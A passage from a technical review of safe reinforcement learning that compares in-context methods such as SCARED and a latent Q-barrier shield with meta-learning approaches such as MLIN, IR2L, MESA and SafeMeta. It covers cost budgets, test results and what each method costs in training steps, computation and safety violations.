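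Honari and colleagues compared the method with others that penalize risk, in five simulated tasks that included walking, avoiding obstacles and handling objects. It was better or about as good in safety or reward, without manual tuning of the threshold. They also used it to train a real robot arm to pour coffee from a mug into a cup, counting spills and collisions as violations. The arm learned to do this smoothly and with little effort. Few of the methods discussed so far have been tested outside simulation. But the arm's performance after training is weak evidence of how much coffee it spilled while learning.

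## Adapting from context instead of retraining

Meta SAC-Lag changes the policy's weights throughout learning. In-context reinforcement learning instead trains a neural network on many tasks first and then fixes its weights. The network improves on a new task because its input includes a record of what has happened in that task so far. ISDAC also adapts with fixed weights, but it reduces its experience to a short list of numbers.

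### How a network with fixed weights can learn

The policy is $\pi(a\mid s,H)$, where the history $H$ contains the states, actions, rewards and costs from all earlier episodes on this task and from the current episode so far. The policy network is usually a transformer because transformers handle long sequences well.

A test world called DarkRoom illustrates how an agent can use its history. It is a 9 by 9 grid with a hidden goal and 25 hidden obstacles, and the agent perceives only its own position. If the agent steps on an obstacle in the first episode, it receives a cost of 1. When it comes near the same cell in the third episode, that step is still in its input, so the agent can go around the obstacle.

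Such agents get better as the history grows, even on tasks that differ a lot from the training tasks. *Towards Provable Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) argues that only a learning process inside the network's ordinary computation can plausibly explain this. *A Survey of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Moeini, Wang and colleagues, 2025) treats that explanation as a hypothesis. Early systems may have just found the most similar training task and acted as if they were in it. Why newer systems generalize better is still an open question. This matters for safety because an agent that only looks for the nearest match may avoid the wrong things on a task that has no close match.

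A network needs one forward pass to choose an action. A weight update also needs a backward pass, which takes more memory and computation, and someone has to choose settings such as the learning rate. Like ISDAC, in-context adaptation needs no inner weight updates, so it avoids both the extra backward pass and the choice of update settings.

Most of the work moves into pre-training, where the network has to learn to explore, remember costs and use what it remembers, across every kind of task it may meet later. Each training example is also long. In DarkRoom, it is a run of 50 episodes on the same map.

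### A cost limit for every episode

Moeini and colleagues call their method SCARED. It pre-trains the network by reinforcement learning on many tasks, with this objective:

$$\max_\theta\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{k=1}^{K}G(\tau_k)\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad\mathbb{E}\big[G_c(\tau_k)\big]\le\delta\ \text{ for every episode } k$$

$G(\tau_k)$ is the total reward of episode $k$, $G_c(\tau_k)$ is its total cost, and $\delta$ is the budget. The limit applies even to the first episode, when the agent knows nothing about the new task. Like most of these methods, this one limits only the expected cost.

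The usual approach would give each episode its own penalty weight. But then the number of episodes would have to be fixed in advance, and the weights for later episodes would get fewer updates, which makes training unstable. SCARED uses a single weight $\lambda$ and charges only for overspending:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_k G(\tau_k)\Big]-\lambda\sum_k\max\big(0,\;\mathbb{E}[G_c(\tau_k)]-\delta\big)$$

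Suppose the budget is 5 and three episodes have expected costs of 9, 5 and 2. The penalty is $4\lambda$. Without the maximum, it would be only $\lambda$, because the last episode is 3 under budget and would offset most of the first episode's excess of 4.

$\lambda$ rises while the episode with the highest cost is over budget and falls when all episodes are under it. If one more unit of cost can never bring more than 0.3 in reward, any $\lambda$ above 0.3 makes exceeding the budget a net loss, so the best policy stays within it. Moeini and colleagues prove that training can converge only to a policy that meets all the limits and earns the most reward possible within them. The proof assumes that every policy update finds the true optimum, and it doesn't show that training converges.

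The algorithm they describe is stricter than the formula because it uses the costs of real episodes. The costliest of 50 real episodes will usually cost more than any episode's expected cost, so $\lambda$ keeps rising for longer. (The printed pseudocode resets the maximum at each episode, so that only the last one counts. This is presumably a slip.)

The policy also receives its remaining budget as an input at each step. In pre-training, each map comes with a random budget, between 1 and 15 in DarkRoom, so a user can choose the limit at test time. However, this input is then the only thing that keeps the agent within the limit, because the penalty and the critic that predicts costs are used only in training and nothing checks the agent's actions.

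Training starts with $\lambda=0$, so the untrained agent pays nothing for breaking the limits. This kind of pre-training belongs in a simulator.

### Tests on unfamiliar maps

Moeini and colleagues used five environments. One is DarkRoom, and two are navigation tasks, with a simple point robot and a car, in which the distance sensors are switched off. In the other two, HalfCheetah and Ant run under a speed limit that they can't observe. The limit differs between tasks, so these robots, unlike ISDAC's, have to find out what is safe.

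In DarkRoom and the navigation tasks, goals and obstacles were mostly near the centre of the map in training and near the edge in testing. The probability of placing one in a cell at distance $d$ from the centre was proportional to $e^{-\alpha d}$ in training and to $e^{\alpha d}$ in testing, with $\alpha=0.5$. Moeini and colleagues prove that the overlap between the two distributions shrinks to zero as $\alpha$ grows without limit.

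At 0.5, the training and test goals still overlap a good deal. On the DarkRoom grid, the formula puts about 18% of training goals in the outermost ring of cells, compared with 62% of test goals, so the agent would have practised on plenty of edge goals. But the proof uses the squared distance. If the program did too, only about one training goal in 2,000 would be in that ring, and the test would be much harder.

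SCARED's reward rose and its cost fell over the episodes in all five environments. It also earned more reward with a larger budget, and nearly all episodes stayed within the limit. The two gradient-based safe meta-learners did not respond comparably to the budget.

However, SCARED became overly cautious when the budget was tight. In a later test on DarkRoom with a budget near 1, it reached the goal in fewer than 10 of 50 episodes.

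### Checking actions against the remaining budget

That test comes from Kwon, Moeini and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, who add a separate safety component to SCARED. It has three learned parts:

- An encoder turns the history and the current state into a list of numbers, called a latent state. Two small networks then produce two versions of it, one for choosing actions and one for judging their safety.
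- A latent dynamics model predicts the next latent state from the current one and the action, while small additional networks predict the reward and cost. The agent never uses these predictions to plan. They only push the encoder to keep the information that determines what happens next.
- Four cost critics estimate how much cost the rest of the episode will bring after a given action. The shield uses the highest of the four estimates.

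If $B$ is the budget left and $z$ is the latent state used for safety, an action $a$ passes when

$$b(a)=B-\max_i\hat Q_{C,i}(z,a)\;\ge\;0$$

An action that fails this condition becomes less likely but remains possible. In DarkRoom, the shield multiplies the action's probability by $e^{b(a)}$, then rescales all the probabilities to add up to 1.

Suppose the agent has 2 units left in its cost budget. Its policy takes a shortcut with probability 0.5, takes a detour with probability 0.3 and waits with probability 0.2. The predicted costs are 4, 1.5 and 0.5, respectively. The shortcut would exceed the budget by 2, so the shield reduces its weight to $0.5\times e^{-2}\approx0.07$. After rescaling, the agent takes the shortcut 12% of the time, takes the detour 53% of the time and waits 35% of the time. With 4 units left, the shield would not have changed these probabilities from the policy's original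 values.

For robots with continuous actions, the shield samples eight actions from the policy and chooses among them in the same way. It doesn't use the policy's probabilities when choosing, because likely actions are already sampled more often. A stricter version discards every action that fails the condition, as SQRL's mask does. The two versions performed similarly in most environments.

In practice the shield is more lenient than the formula. It multiplies the remaining budget by 1.25 or 1.5 before comparing, so it can allow an action predicted to exceed the remaining budget by up to 50% without penalty.

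### What the shield's theorem promises

Kwon and colleagues prove that the margin $b$ shrinks at each step by at most the critics' error plus an amount that depends on the dynamics model's error. These errors add up over an episode. If they come to 0.1 per step, the agent could exceed its budget by 3 units in a 30-step episode, even if it always picked the action with the lowest predicted cost. The theorem covers the unmultiplied budget and doesn't guarantee that the shielded agent is safe, as Kwon and colleagues acknowledge.

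### Joint training before deployment

The shield's parts learn in the same pre-training phase as the policy, from the same experience and without extra rounds of training. All weights then stay fixed, so the safety component is finished before the target task begins. The method is therefore both joint, like the single-loop shields, and pre-trained.

In DarkRoom the shield is active while the agent gathers its training data. In the other environments the shield receives only one candidate action at a time during training, so it can't change anything. Those four policies first run with a working shield on the test tasks. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues' drone flew badly when they added a filter after training, and these policies could have a similar problem.

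### Results with and without the shield

The comparison with SCARED tells us most about the shield, because both methods use the same policy training and the same number of rounds. These are averages over 100 test tasks in three of the environments:

| Environment | Reward, SCARED | Reward, with shield | Cost, SCARED | Cost, with shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DarkRoom | 0.62 | 0.90 | 1.66 | 0.87 |
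| Ant | 247.8 | 324.4 | 1.34 | 0.34 |
| HalfCheetah | 252.8 | 154.3 | 1.84 | 0.35 |

In DarkRoom, where reaching the goal earns a reward of 1, the shielded agent succeeded in 90% of episodes and hit about half as many obstacles. With a budget near 1, it reached the goal in more than 40 of 50 episodes.

In the two navigation tasks, the shielded agent earned more reward than SCARED early on, but its costs were higher in the first one or two episodes and 20 to 25% lower after that. Kwon and colleagues' objective allows the higher early costs because it limits the average cost over all episodes, while SCARED's objective limits the cost of each episode. For a real robot, the first episodes on a new task may matter most.

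In HalfCheetah, reward fell by 39%. In about a fifth of decisions, none of the sampled actions passed the condition, and sampling more didn't help. Yet the average cost was 0.35 against an average budget of 2.5, so many of these rejections were probably mistaken. The dynamics model's error was also at least five times as large as in any other environment. The policy wasn't trained with the shield, which could have contributed, but the Ant policy wasn't either and did well.

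Kwon and colleagues also removed parts of the method in DarkRoom:

| Version | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.898 | 0.920 |
| One cost critic instead of four | 0.770 | 1.240 |
| Shield without dynamics learning | 0.770 | 1.747 |
| Dynamics learning without the shield | 0.808 | 2.002 |
| SCARED | 0.625 | 1.660 |

Without the shield, the agent keeps two thirds of the gain in reward over SCARED, but its cost more than doubles and ends up above SCARED's. Much of the extra reward therefore comes from a better encoder. The shield alone doesn't lower the cost below SCARED's either. It seems to need critics that work from a good description of the situation. This is good evidence for training the parts together, though it comes only from the simplest of the five environments.

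### How fair the comparisons are

The shielded agent did better than the safe meta-learners in most tests. SafeMeta earned more reward on HalfCheetah, but it often went far over the cost budget of 1, with an average cost of around 6.

The meta-learners probably had enough data. They trained for up to 15,000 rounds of 20 tasks each, almost certainly more experience than the million or so steps that SCARED needed in DarkRoom. But their networks were much smaller, with 205,510 weights compared with about 6 million for SCARED. Moeini and colleagues describe the two sizes as comparable, although the 6 million figure is also theirs, given elsewhere.

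The tasks also favour a method with a memory, because an agent that can't look back at earlier episodes has to store the position of every hidden obstacle in its weights. The results therefore support in-context learning for tasks that require remembering past episodes, but are weaker evidence for other tasks. ISDAC would have been a more informative comparison because it also adapts without changing its weights.

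Another baseline, Safe Algorithm Distillation (Safe AD), performs worse in these papers than it can with better training logs. It trains a transformer to imitate the logs of an ordinary safe learning algorithm, from its first attempts to its final policy. With those logs, its reward on HalfCheetah stayed below zero. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, Moeini and colleagues, 2026) replaced them with logs from a purpose-built teacher. The teacher searches for the hidden task, more aggressively when more budget is left, and then switches to an expert that stays within the remaining budget. Trained on these logs, Safe AD earned a reward of 207 on HalfCheetah.

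The quality of the logs can therefore determine whether imitation works at all. However, somebody has to design the search and the expert for every environment, and the new version has not been compared with SCARED or the shield.

### Average costs can hide overspending

The same study tests a simpler correction called A-Lag. It makes actions with a high predicted immediate cost less likely, by an amount that depends on a single number. After each test episode, that number rises if the episode went over budget and falls if it stayed under. The network's weights don't change.

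A-Lag had a lower average cost than Safe AD in all five environments and a lower final reward in four. But on HalfCheetah it exceeded its budget more often, in 15.8% of episodes compared with 12.3% for Safe AD. On Ant it exceeded the budget about half as often as Safe AD, but by about 12 units each time instead of 6, so the average excess was the same. Kwon and colleagues conclude that studies should report how often an agent exceeds its budget and by how much. The shield's results include averages that don't show either figure.

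### When the new task is far from the training tasks

The tests with goals near the edge show that these agents can cope with a different layout of familiar things. The speed limits tested were new values from the same range as in training. None of the tests introduced a new kind of hazard or a damaged robot, the case MESA addressed. An agent with fixed weights can record the cost of an unfamiliar hazard in its history, but it may never have learned how to use that record.

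A long deployment is already enough to cause failure. Kwon and colleagues trained the shielded navigation agents on histories of about 20 episodes and then let them run for 100 on the same task:

| | Reward, episode 20 | Reward, episode 100 | Cost, episode 20 | Cost, episode 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point robot | 0.64 | 0.34 | 1.7 | 11.5 |
| Car | 0.91 | 0.05 | 1.4 | 2.3 |

The car had nearly mastered its task by episode 20, but by episode 50 it almost never reached the goal. The agent dropped the oldest steps as new ones came in, so the input was never longer than in training. Keeping the input short is therefore not enough to prevent this decline.

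Training on longer histories helped in DarkRoom. After 50 episodes, an agent trained on histories of about 10 episodes had a reward of 0.53 and a cost of 4.7, while one trained on histories of about 50 had a reward of 0.98 and a cost of 0.6. But pre-training on longer histories takes more compute, and a robot that works for months will build up a longer history than any it trained on. Clearing the history every 20 episodes might prevent the collapse, but the agent would then have to rediscover every hidden obstacle.

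## What each way of training costs and assumes

Almost every method described so far makes learning on the target task safer by doing extra work beforehand. A full account of that work includes four things: the environment steps, the computation and memory for updating the weights, the violations along the way, and the logs or simulators the method requires. Few papers report all four, and they use different units, so any comparison takes some arithmetic.

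### MLIN and IR2L counted in steps

In each generation, MLIN tests 480 candidates on 4 goals for 2,000 steps each:

$$480\times4\times2{,}000=3.84\text{ million steps}$$

Grbic and Risi plot fitness against generations but don't state in the text how many generations a run lasted. The mutation settings allow a rough estimate. The random changes to the weights start with a standard deviation of 0.01, which shrinks by 0.1% at a time until it reaches 0.001. If it shrinks once per generation, reaching 0.001 takes about 2,300 generations, or 8.8 billion steps. The actual runs may have been much shorter.

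IR2L's instinct network trains for 300 epochs of 216,000 steps. The total of 64.8 million steps equals about 17 generations of MLIN. The helper policy has to be trained first, and Grbic and Risi don't state how long that took. If it also took 300 epochs, pre-training comes to 129.6 million steps, or about 34 generations. MLIN's evolution probably ran for longer than that, so IR2L appears to need fewer steps.

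The step count doesn't include how much computation each step takes. To choose one action, MLIN runs a policy and an instinct network with about 23,000 weights between them. IR2L's two networks have more than a million, judging by their layer sizes. The instinct phase therefore takes as much network arithmetic as about 770 generations of MLIN, not the 17 that the step count gives. Safety Gym's physics also takes longer to simulate than MLIN's dot on a flat map. But MLIN would probably need larger networks in Safety Gym too, so the two papers don't show which method needs less computation. Grbic and Risi call the outer loop computationally demanding and IR2L more efficient, but they never ran both methods on the same task.

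The argument is still a good one, because the number of training steps MLIN needs grows with the length of a lifetime. Each generation contains 1,920 lifetimes, one for each pairing of candidate and goal. A lifetime on the small map is 2,000 steps, but in Safety Gym a new policy took about 64.5 million steps to learn the Buttons task. If each of MLIN's lifetimes had to be that long, a single generation would take 124 billion steps, about 1,900 times as many as IR2L's whole instinct phase.

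The outer loop lets an MLIN agent adapt to one of its goals after a single update, while every policy that IR2L protects starts from random weights and needs its own 64.5 million steps. Comparing only the pre-training leaves out this difference, which matters more with each additional task.

Tuning also takes computation that is easy to overlook. Grbic and Risi searched for good values of the two settings in the instinct network's reward, and each trial presumably involved training an instinct network. As a hypothetical example, ten full-length trials would take 648 million steps, as many as 169 generations of MLIN. MLIN needs less tuning by hand because evolution also adjusts the learning rate and the noise level.

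### What makes an outer loop expensive

The number of environment steps in each generation of an evolutionary outer loop is the population size times the number of tasks times the length of a lifetime. The population has to be large because the algorithm learns little from each candidate. It reduces 8,000 steps of experience to one score and uses that score only to decide which candidates become parents.

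However, the work is easy to divide among many machines, because the candidates exchange nothing during their lifetimes and only their final scores are collected. Grbic and Risi describe their population as 60 processors times 8. If all 480 candidates run at once, a generation takes as long as 8,000 consecutive steps. IR2L can also collect its episodes in parallel, but its 300 updates have to follow one another, and each needs at least one complete episode of 1,000 steps. It therefore takes at least 300,000 consecutive steps, about as many as 37 or 38 generations of MLIN. With enough machines, an outer loop can use far more computation than sequential pre-training and still finish in a similar time.

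Memory isn't a problem for evolution either. At ordinary precision, all 480 candidates fit into about 66 megabytes. A longer lifetime doesn't increase this, because the algorithm doesn't need to store how a policy changed while it learned.

A gradient-based outer loop needs fewer trials because it computes which way to change each weight instead of a single score. This requires tracing the effect of the starting weights through every inner step, with second derivatives at each one. The software must keep the intermediate results of these steps until it has measured the final loss, so memory grows with the number of inner steps.

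Luo and colleagues trained MESA and a pooled critic with the same network for the same number of rounds, so the computation each needs can be compared more directly than usual. In each round, MESA used 2,560 recorded steps from five logs, ten times as many as the pooled critic. Tracing the outer gradient back through the five inner updates adds about as much computation as the updates themselves. By a rough count, a round of MESA therefore takes about 15 times as much computation as a round of pooling.

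That is practical for a small critic with a single inner step. For one batch, the software keeps about 131,000 hidden-layer values, or half a megabyte. On the new robot, however, the critic takes 500 steps. Preparing it for all 500 would require about 1.3 gigabytes for these values across the five logs, and 500 inner updates per log before each change to the starting weights. The memory would fit on an ordinary graphics card, but training would take hundreds of times as long.

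Methods without an outer loop can also need second derivatives. Ju and colleagues penalize large gradients of the safety score with respect to the critic's inputs, to keep the critic's output smooth. Training on this penalty means differentiating a gradient, as in MAML, but the calculation involves only one network at one point in training, so there is no chain of inner steps to store. The method's main additional computation comes from its five critics.

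### Violations before the target task

MESA is the best-documented case because Luo and colleagues state how many violations their logs contain. The totals here are the average number of violations per log multiplied by the number of logs.

| Task | Violations per training log | Training logs | Total | Violations in the new log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation 1 | 680 | 20–25 | 13,600–17,000 | 15 |
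| Navigation 2 | 1,200 | 20–25 | 24,000–30,000 | 36 |
| Pole balancing | 4,500 | 20 | 90,000 | 200 |
| HalfCheetah | 14,000 | 4 | 56,000 | 2,400 |
| Ant | 113,000 | 3 | 339,000 | 11,200 |

Each of these violations is a step spent in an unsafe state, so one accident can produce many. While the logs were being recorded, episodes continued after a violation, so an Ant robot lying on its torso could add one at every step until the episode ended. The Ant's 113,000 violations per log come from 400 episodes and may represent only a few hundred falls. Once the protected learning starts, the first violation ends the episode, so each one is a separate accident. Adding the violations before the target task to those during it would therefore be misleading.

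The last column matters most for a real robot. The training logs can come from a simulator, or from accidents that earlier robots have already had, in which case MESA needs no new violations to train its critic. The new log can only come from the new environment, and MESA's outer loop doesn't make it possible to collect those violations somewhere safer. For HalfCheetah, a quarter of the log was enough, which would reduce 2,400 violations to about 600, still a lot for a machine with a broken joint.

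MLIN's total number of violations isn't reported. An untrained agent on the same map committed 75.9 violations while exploring. If every lifetime in the first generation were that bad, they would add up to about 146,000 violations. The true figure may be lower, because an untrained instinct network roughly halves the agent's movements. Each later generation adds to the total, but by less and less as the candidates improve.

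Grbic and Risi don't report the collisions in IR2L's instinct phase either. If the agent had collided on one step in a thousand, it would have collided 64,800 times, over a hundred times the median of 608 during learning on the Buttons task.

Safe AD's logs deliberately include dangerous behaviour. Kwon and colleagues describe the logs for the continuous-control tasks as running from high-cost exploration to nearly safe behaviour. A log with only safe episodes would require fewer violations but would leave out the improvement that the transformer is supposed to copy.

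Ni and Kamgarpour's bounds count only samples from the real task, so a low bound doesn't rule out many accidents in the simulator or a large amount of computation.

### Epochs, iterations and steps

How the in-context methods compare on amount of training can depend heavily on the unit used. Kwon and colleagues train SCARED and their shield for 3,000 epochs on three of their environments and 2,000 on the other two. They train the gradient-based baselines, SafeMeta and MAML with a penalty, for up to 15,000 iterations, though most runs converged earlier. Safe AD's training data is measured in environment steps, with 2 to 5 million for each continuous-control environment and 50,000 for each of three cost limits in DarkRoom.

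Each epoch of SCARED has 1,500 steps in each training environment and then 1,000 batches of weight updates. Over 3,000 epochs, that makes 4.5 million steps per environment and 3 million batches. Each iteration of SafeMeta covers 20 tasks, and the listed batch size for continuous control is 1,500. If this is the number of steps collected for each task, 15,000 iterations take 450 million steps in total.

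So how much more training did SafeMeta get than SCARED? Here are three answers, taking the longest runs of both:

| Unit | SCARED with the shield | SafeMeta | SafeMeta relative to SCARED |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rounds of training | 3,000 epochs | 15,000 iterations | 5 times as many |
| Environment steps | 4.5 million per training environment | about 450 million in total | 100 times as many, if SCARED uses one environment at a time |
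| Updates to the shared weights | 3 million batches | 15,000 | 1/200 as many |

These figures leave out the size of each update. Each of SCARED's batches contains 32 sequences of up to 1,500 steps. Over 3 million batches, the transformer may process 144 billion steps, so it trains on the same experience many thousands of times. Nearly all of the work goes into training the network rather than collecting the data.

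The shield needs no extra epochs, but each update involves several more networks and so takes more computation. Kwon and colleagues list the GPUs they used, A100s and H100s with 80 GB of memory, but don't give the hours of use in their description of computing resources.

Training length for the same algorithm can also vary widely between papers. Xu and Zhu plot SafeMeta's training for 300 iterations on Half-Cheetah and 500 on a navigation task, compared with Kwon and colleagues' limit of 15,000. Their timing comparison is normalized, so it doesn't give hours either. A fair comparison would need the total hours on the same hardware and the number of environment steps, for agents that reach the same level of reward and safety.

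### The methods side by side

| Method | Environment steps before the target task | Computation and memory | Violations before the target task | Data or simulator required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLIN | 3.84 million per generation; number of generations not stated in the text | 1,920 short PPO runs per generation, no second derivatives | Total not reported | Simulator; several tasks with the same hazards |
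| IR2L | 64.8 million for the instinct network; helper's phase not stated | Ordinary PPO | Not reported | One task where collisions do no harm |
| SQRL | 50,000 to 1 million | Ordinary learning plus a safety critic | Allowed | One task where failures are acceptable |
| MESA | 200,000 to 1.6 million, already recorded | Second derivatives through one inner step | 13,600 to 339,000 in the training logs; 15 to 11,200 in the new log | Logs from several environments and a short log from the new one |
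| Jointly trained walking shield | No earlier phase | Five critics; second derivatives for one penalty | No earlier phase; falls during learning not reported | Simulator, used for all the training |
| SafeMeta | Up to about 450 million, by the estimate above | First derivatives only | Cost plotted during training, without a total | Simulator; a distribution of tasks |
| SCARED with the shield | 3 to 4.5 million per training environment | 2 to 3 million batches for a transformer | No penalty at the start of training | Simulator; a distribution of tasks |
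| Safe AD | 2 to 5 million for continuous control | Imitation of logs by a transformer | Deliberately included in the logs | Complete learning histories of a safe algorithm |

The rows describe different tasks, so a smaller number doesn't necessarily mean a more efficient method. For example, SQRL's walking robot learned with soft actor-critic, which reuses each step many times, while IR2L used PPO, which discards its data after every update. Part of the gap between half a million steps and 64.8 million probably comes from the choice of algorithm rather than the safety component.

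In practice, the choice often depends on the last column. A company with a good simulator can use any of these methods if it has enough computing power. Without a good simulator, it could use MESA if it has accident logs from similar machines, or pre-train SQRL's critic on a slow robot with a person standing by. MLIN would be infeasible because nobody can run 1,920 robot lifetimes per generation on real hardware.

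### Spreading a fixed cost over many tasks

An outer loop has a high cost that an engineer pays once, and it may then make each new task cheaper. Whether this is worthwhile depends on the number of tasks. Let $F$ be the cost of preparation and $p$ the cost of learning one target task afterwards. For $n$ tasks, the total is $F+np$. An outer loop and sequential pre-training cost the same when

$$n=\frac{F_{\text{outer}}-F_{\text{seq}}}{p_{\text{seq}}-p_{\text{outer}}}$$

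The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose an outer loop takes 2,000 million simulated steps, after which each target task takes 1 million. Sequential pre-training takes 100 million steps, but each target task then takes 20 million, because the policy starts from random weights. The two methods take the same total number of steps at $1{,}900/19=100$ target tasks, and the outer loop takes fewer beyond that.

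| Number of target tasks | Steps per task with an outer loop | Steps per task with sequential pre-training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,001 million | 120 million |
| 10 | 201 million | 30 million |
| 100 | 21 million | 21 million |
| 1,000 | 3 million | 20.1 million |

This calculation treats all steps as equal, which is right if the target tasks are also simulated. On a physical robot, steps take real time and wear out the machine. If one real step counts as much as 100 simulated ones, the saving on each task is equivalent to 1,900 million simulated steps instead of 19 million, and the first task alone makes up for the steps used in the outer loop. The weight given to a real step can therefore matter more than the efficiency of the training algorithm.

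The same formula can include violations. Suppose each violation on the target task counts as 1 million simulated steps. If the outer loop prevents 19 violations per task, the saving in the all-simulated example doubles and the break-even point falls from 100 tasks to 50. If it causes 19 more per task than the alternative, the saving disappears and the outer loop never breaks even. Nobody knows which case applies to MLIN and IR2L, because no experiment has compared their violations on the same task.

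The saving also depends on how similar the tasks are. Khattar and colleagues prove bounds on lost reward and violations, averaged over tasks, which tighten as the tasks become more alike. If the target tasks in the example were so varied that the outer loop saved only half as many steps on each, it would take 200 tasks to save as many steps as the outer loop used. Their method improves its starting point as tasks arrive, so it doesn't need a long separate phase at the beginning, but the first tasks benefit little and any violations on them happen during real use.

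Finally, the tasks have to arrive before the preparation goes out of date. If the company in the example redesigns its robot after 50 tasks and has to train everything again, the outer loop will have used 2,050 million steps by then, compared with 1,100 million for sequential pre-training. An instinct network or a safety critic might still work with new goals, but a heavier body or weaker brakes would change which actions are safe, and the preparation would have to be repeated.
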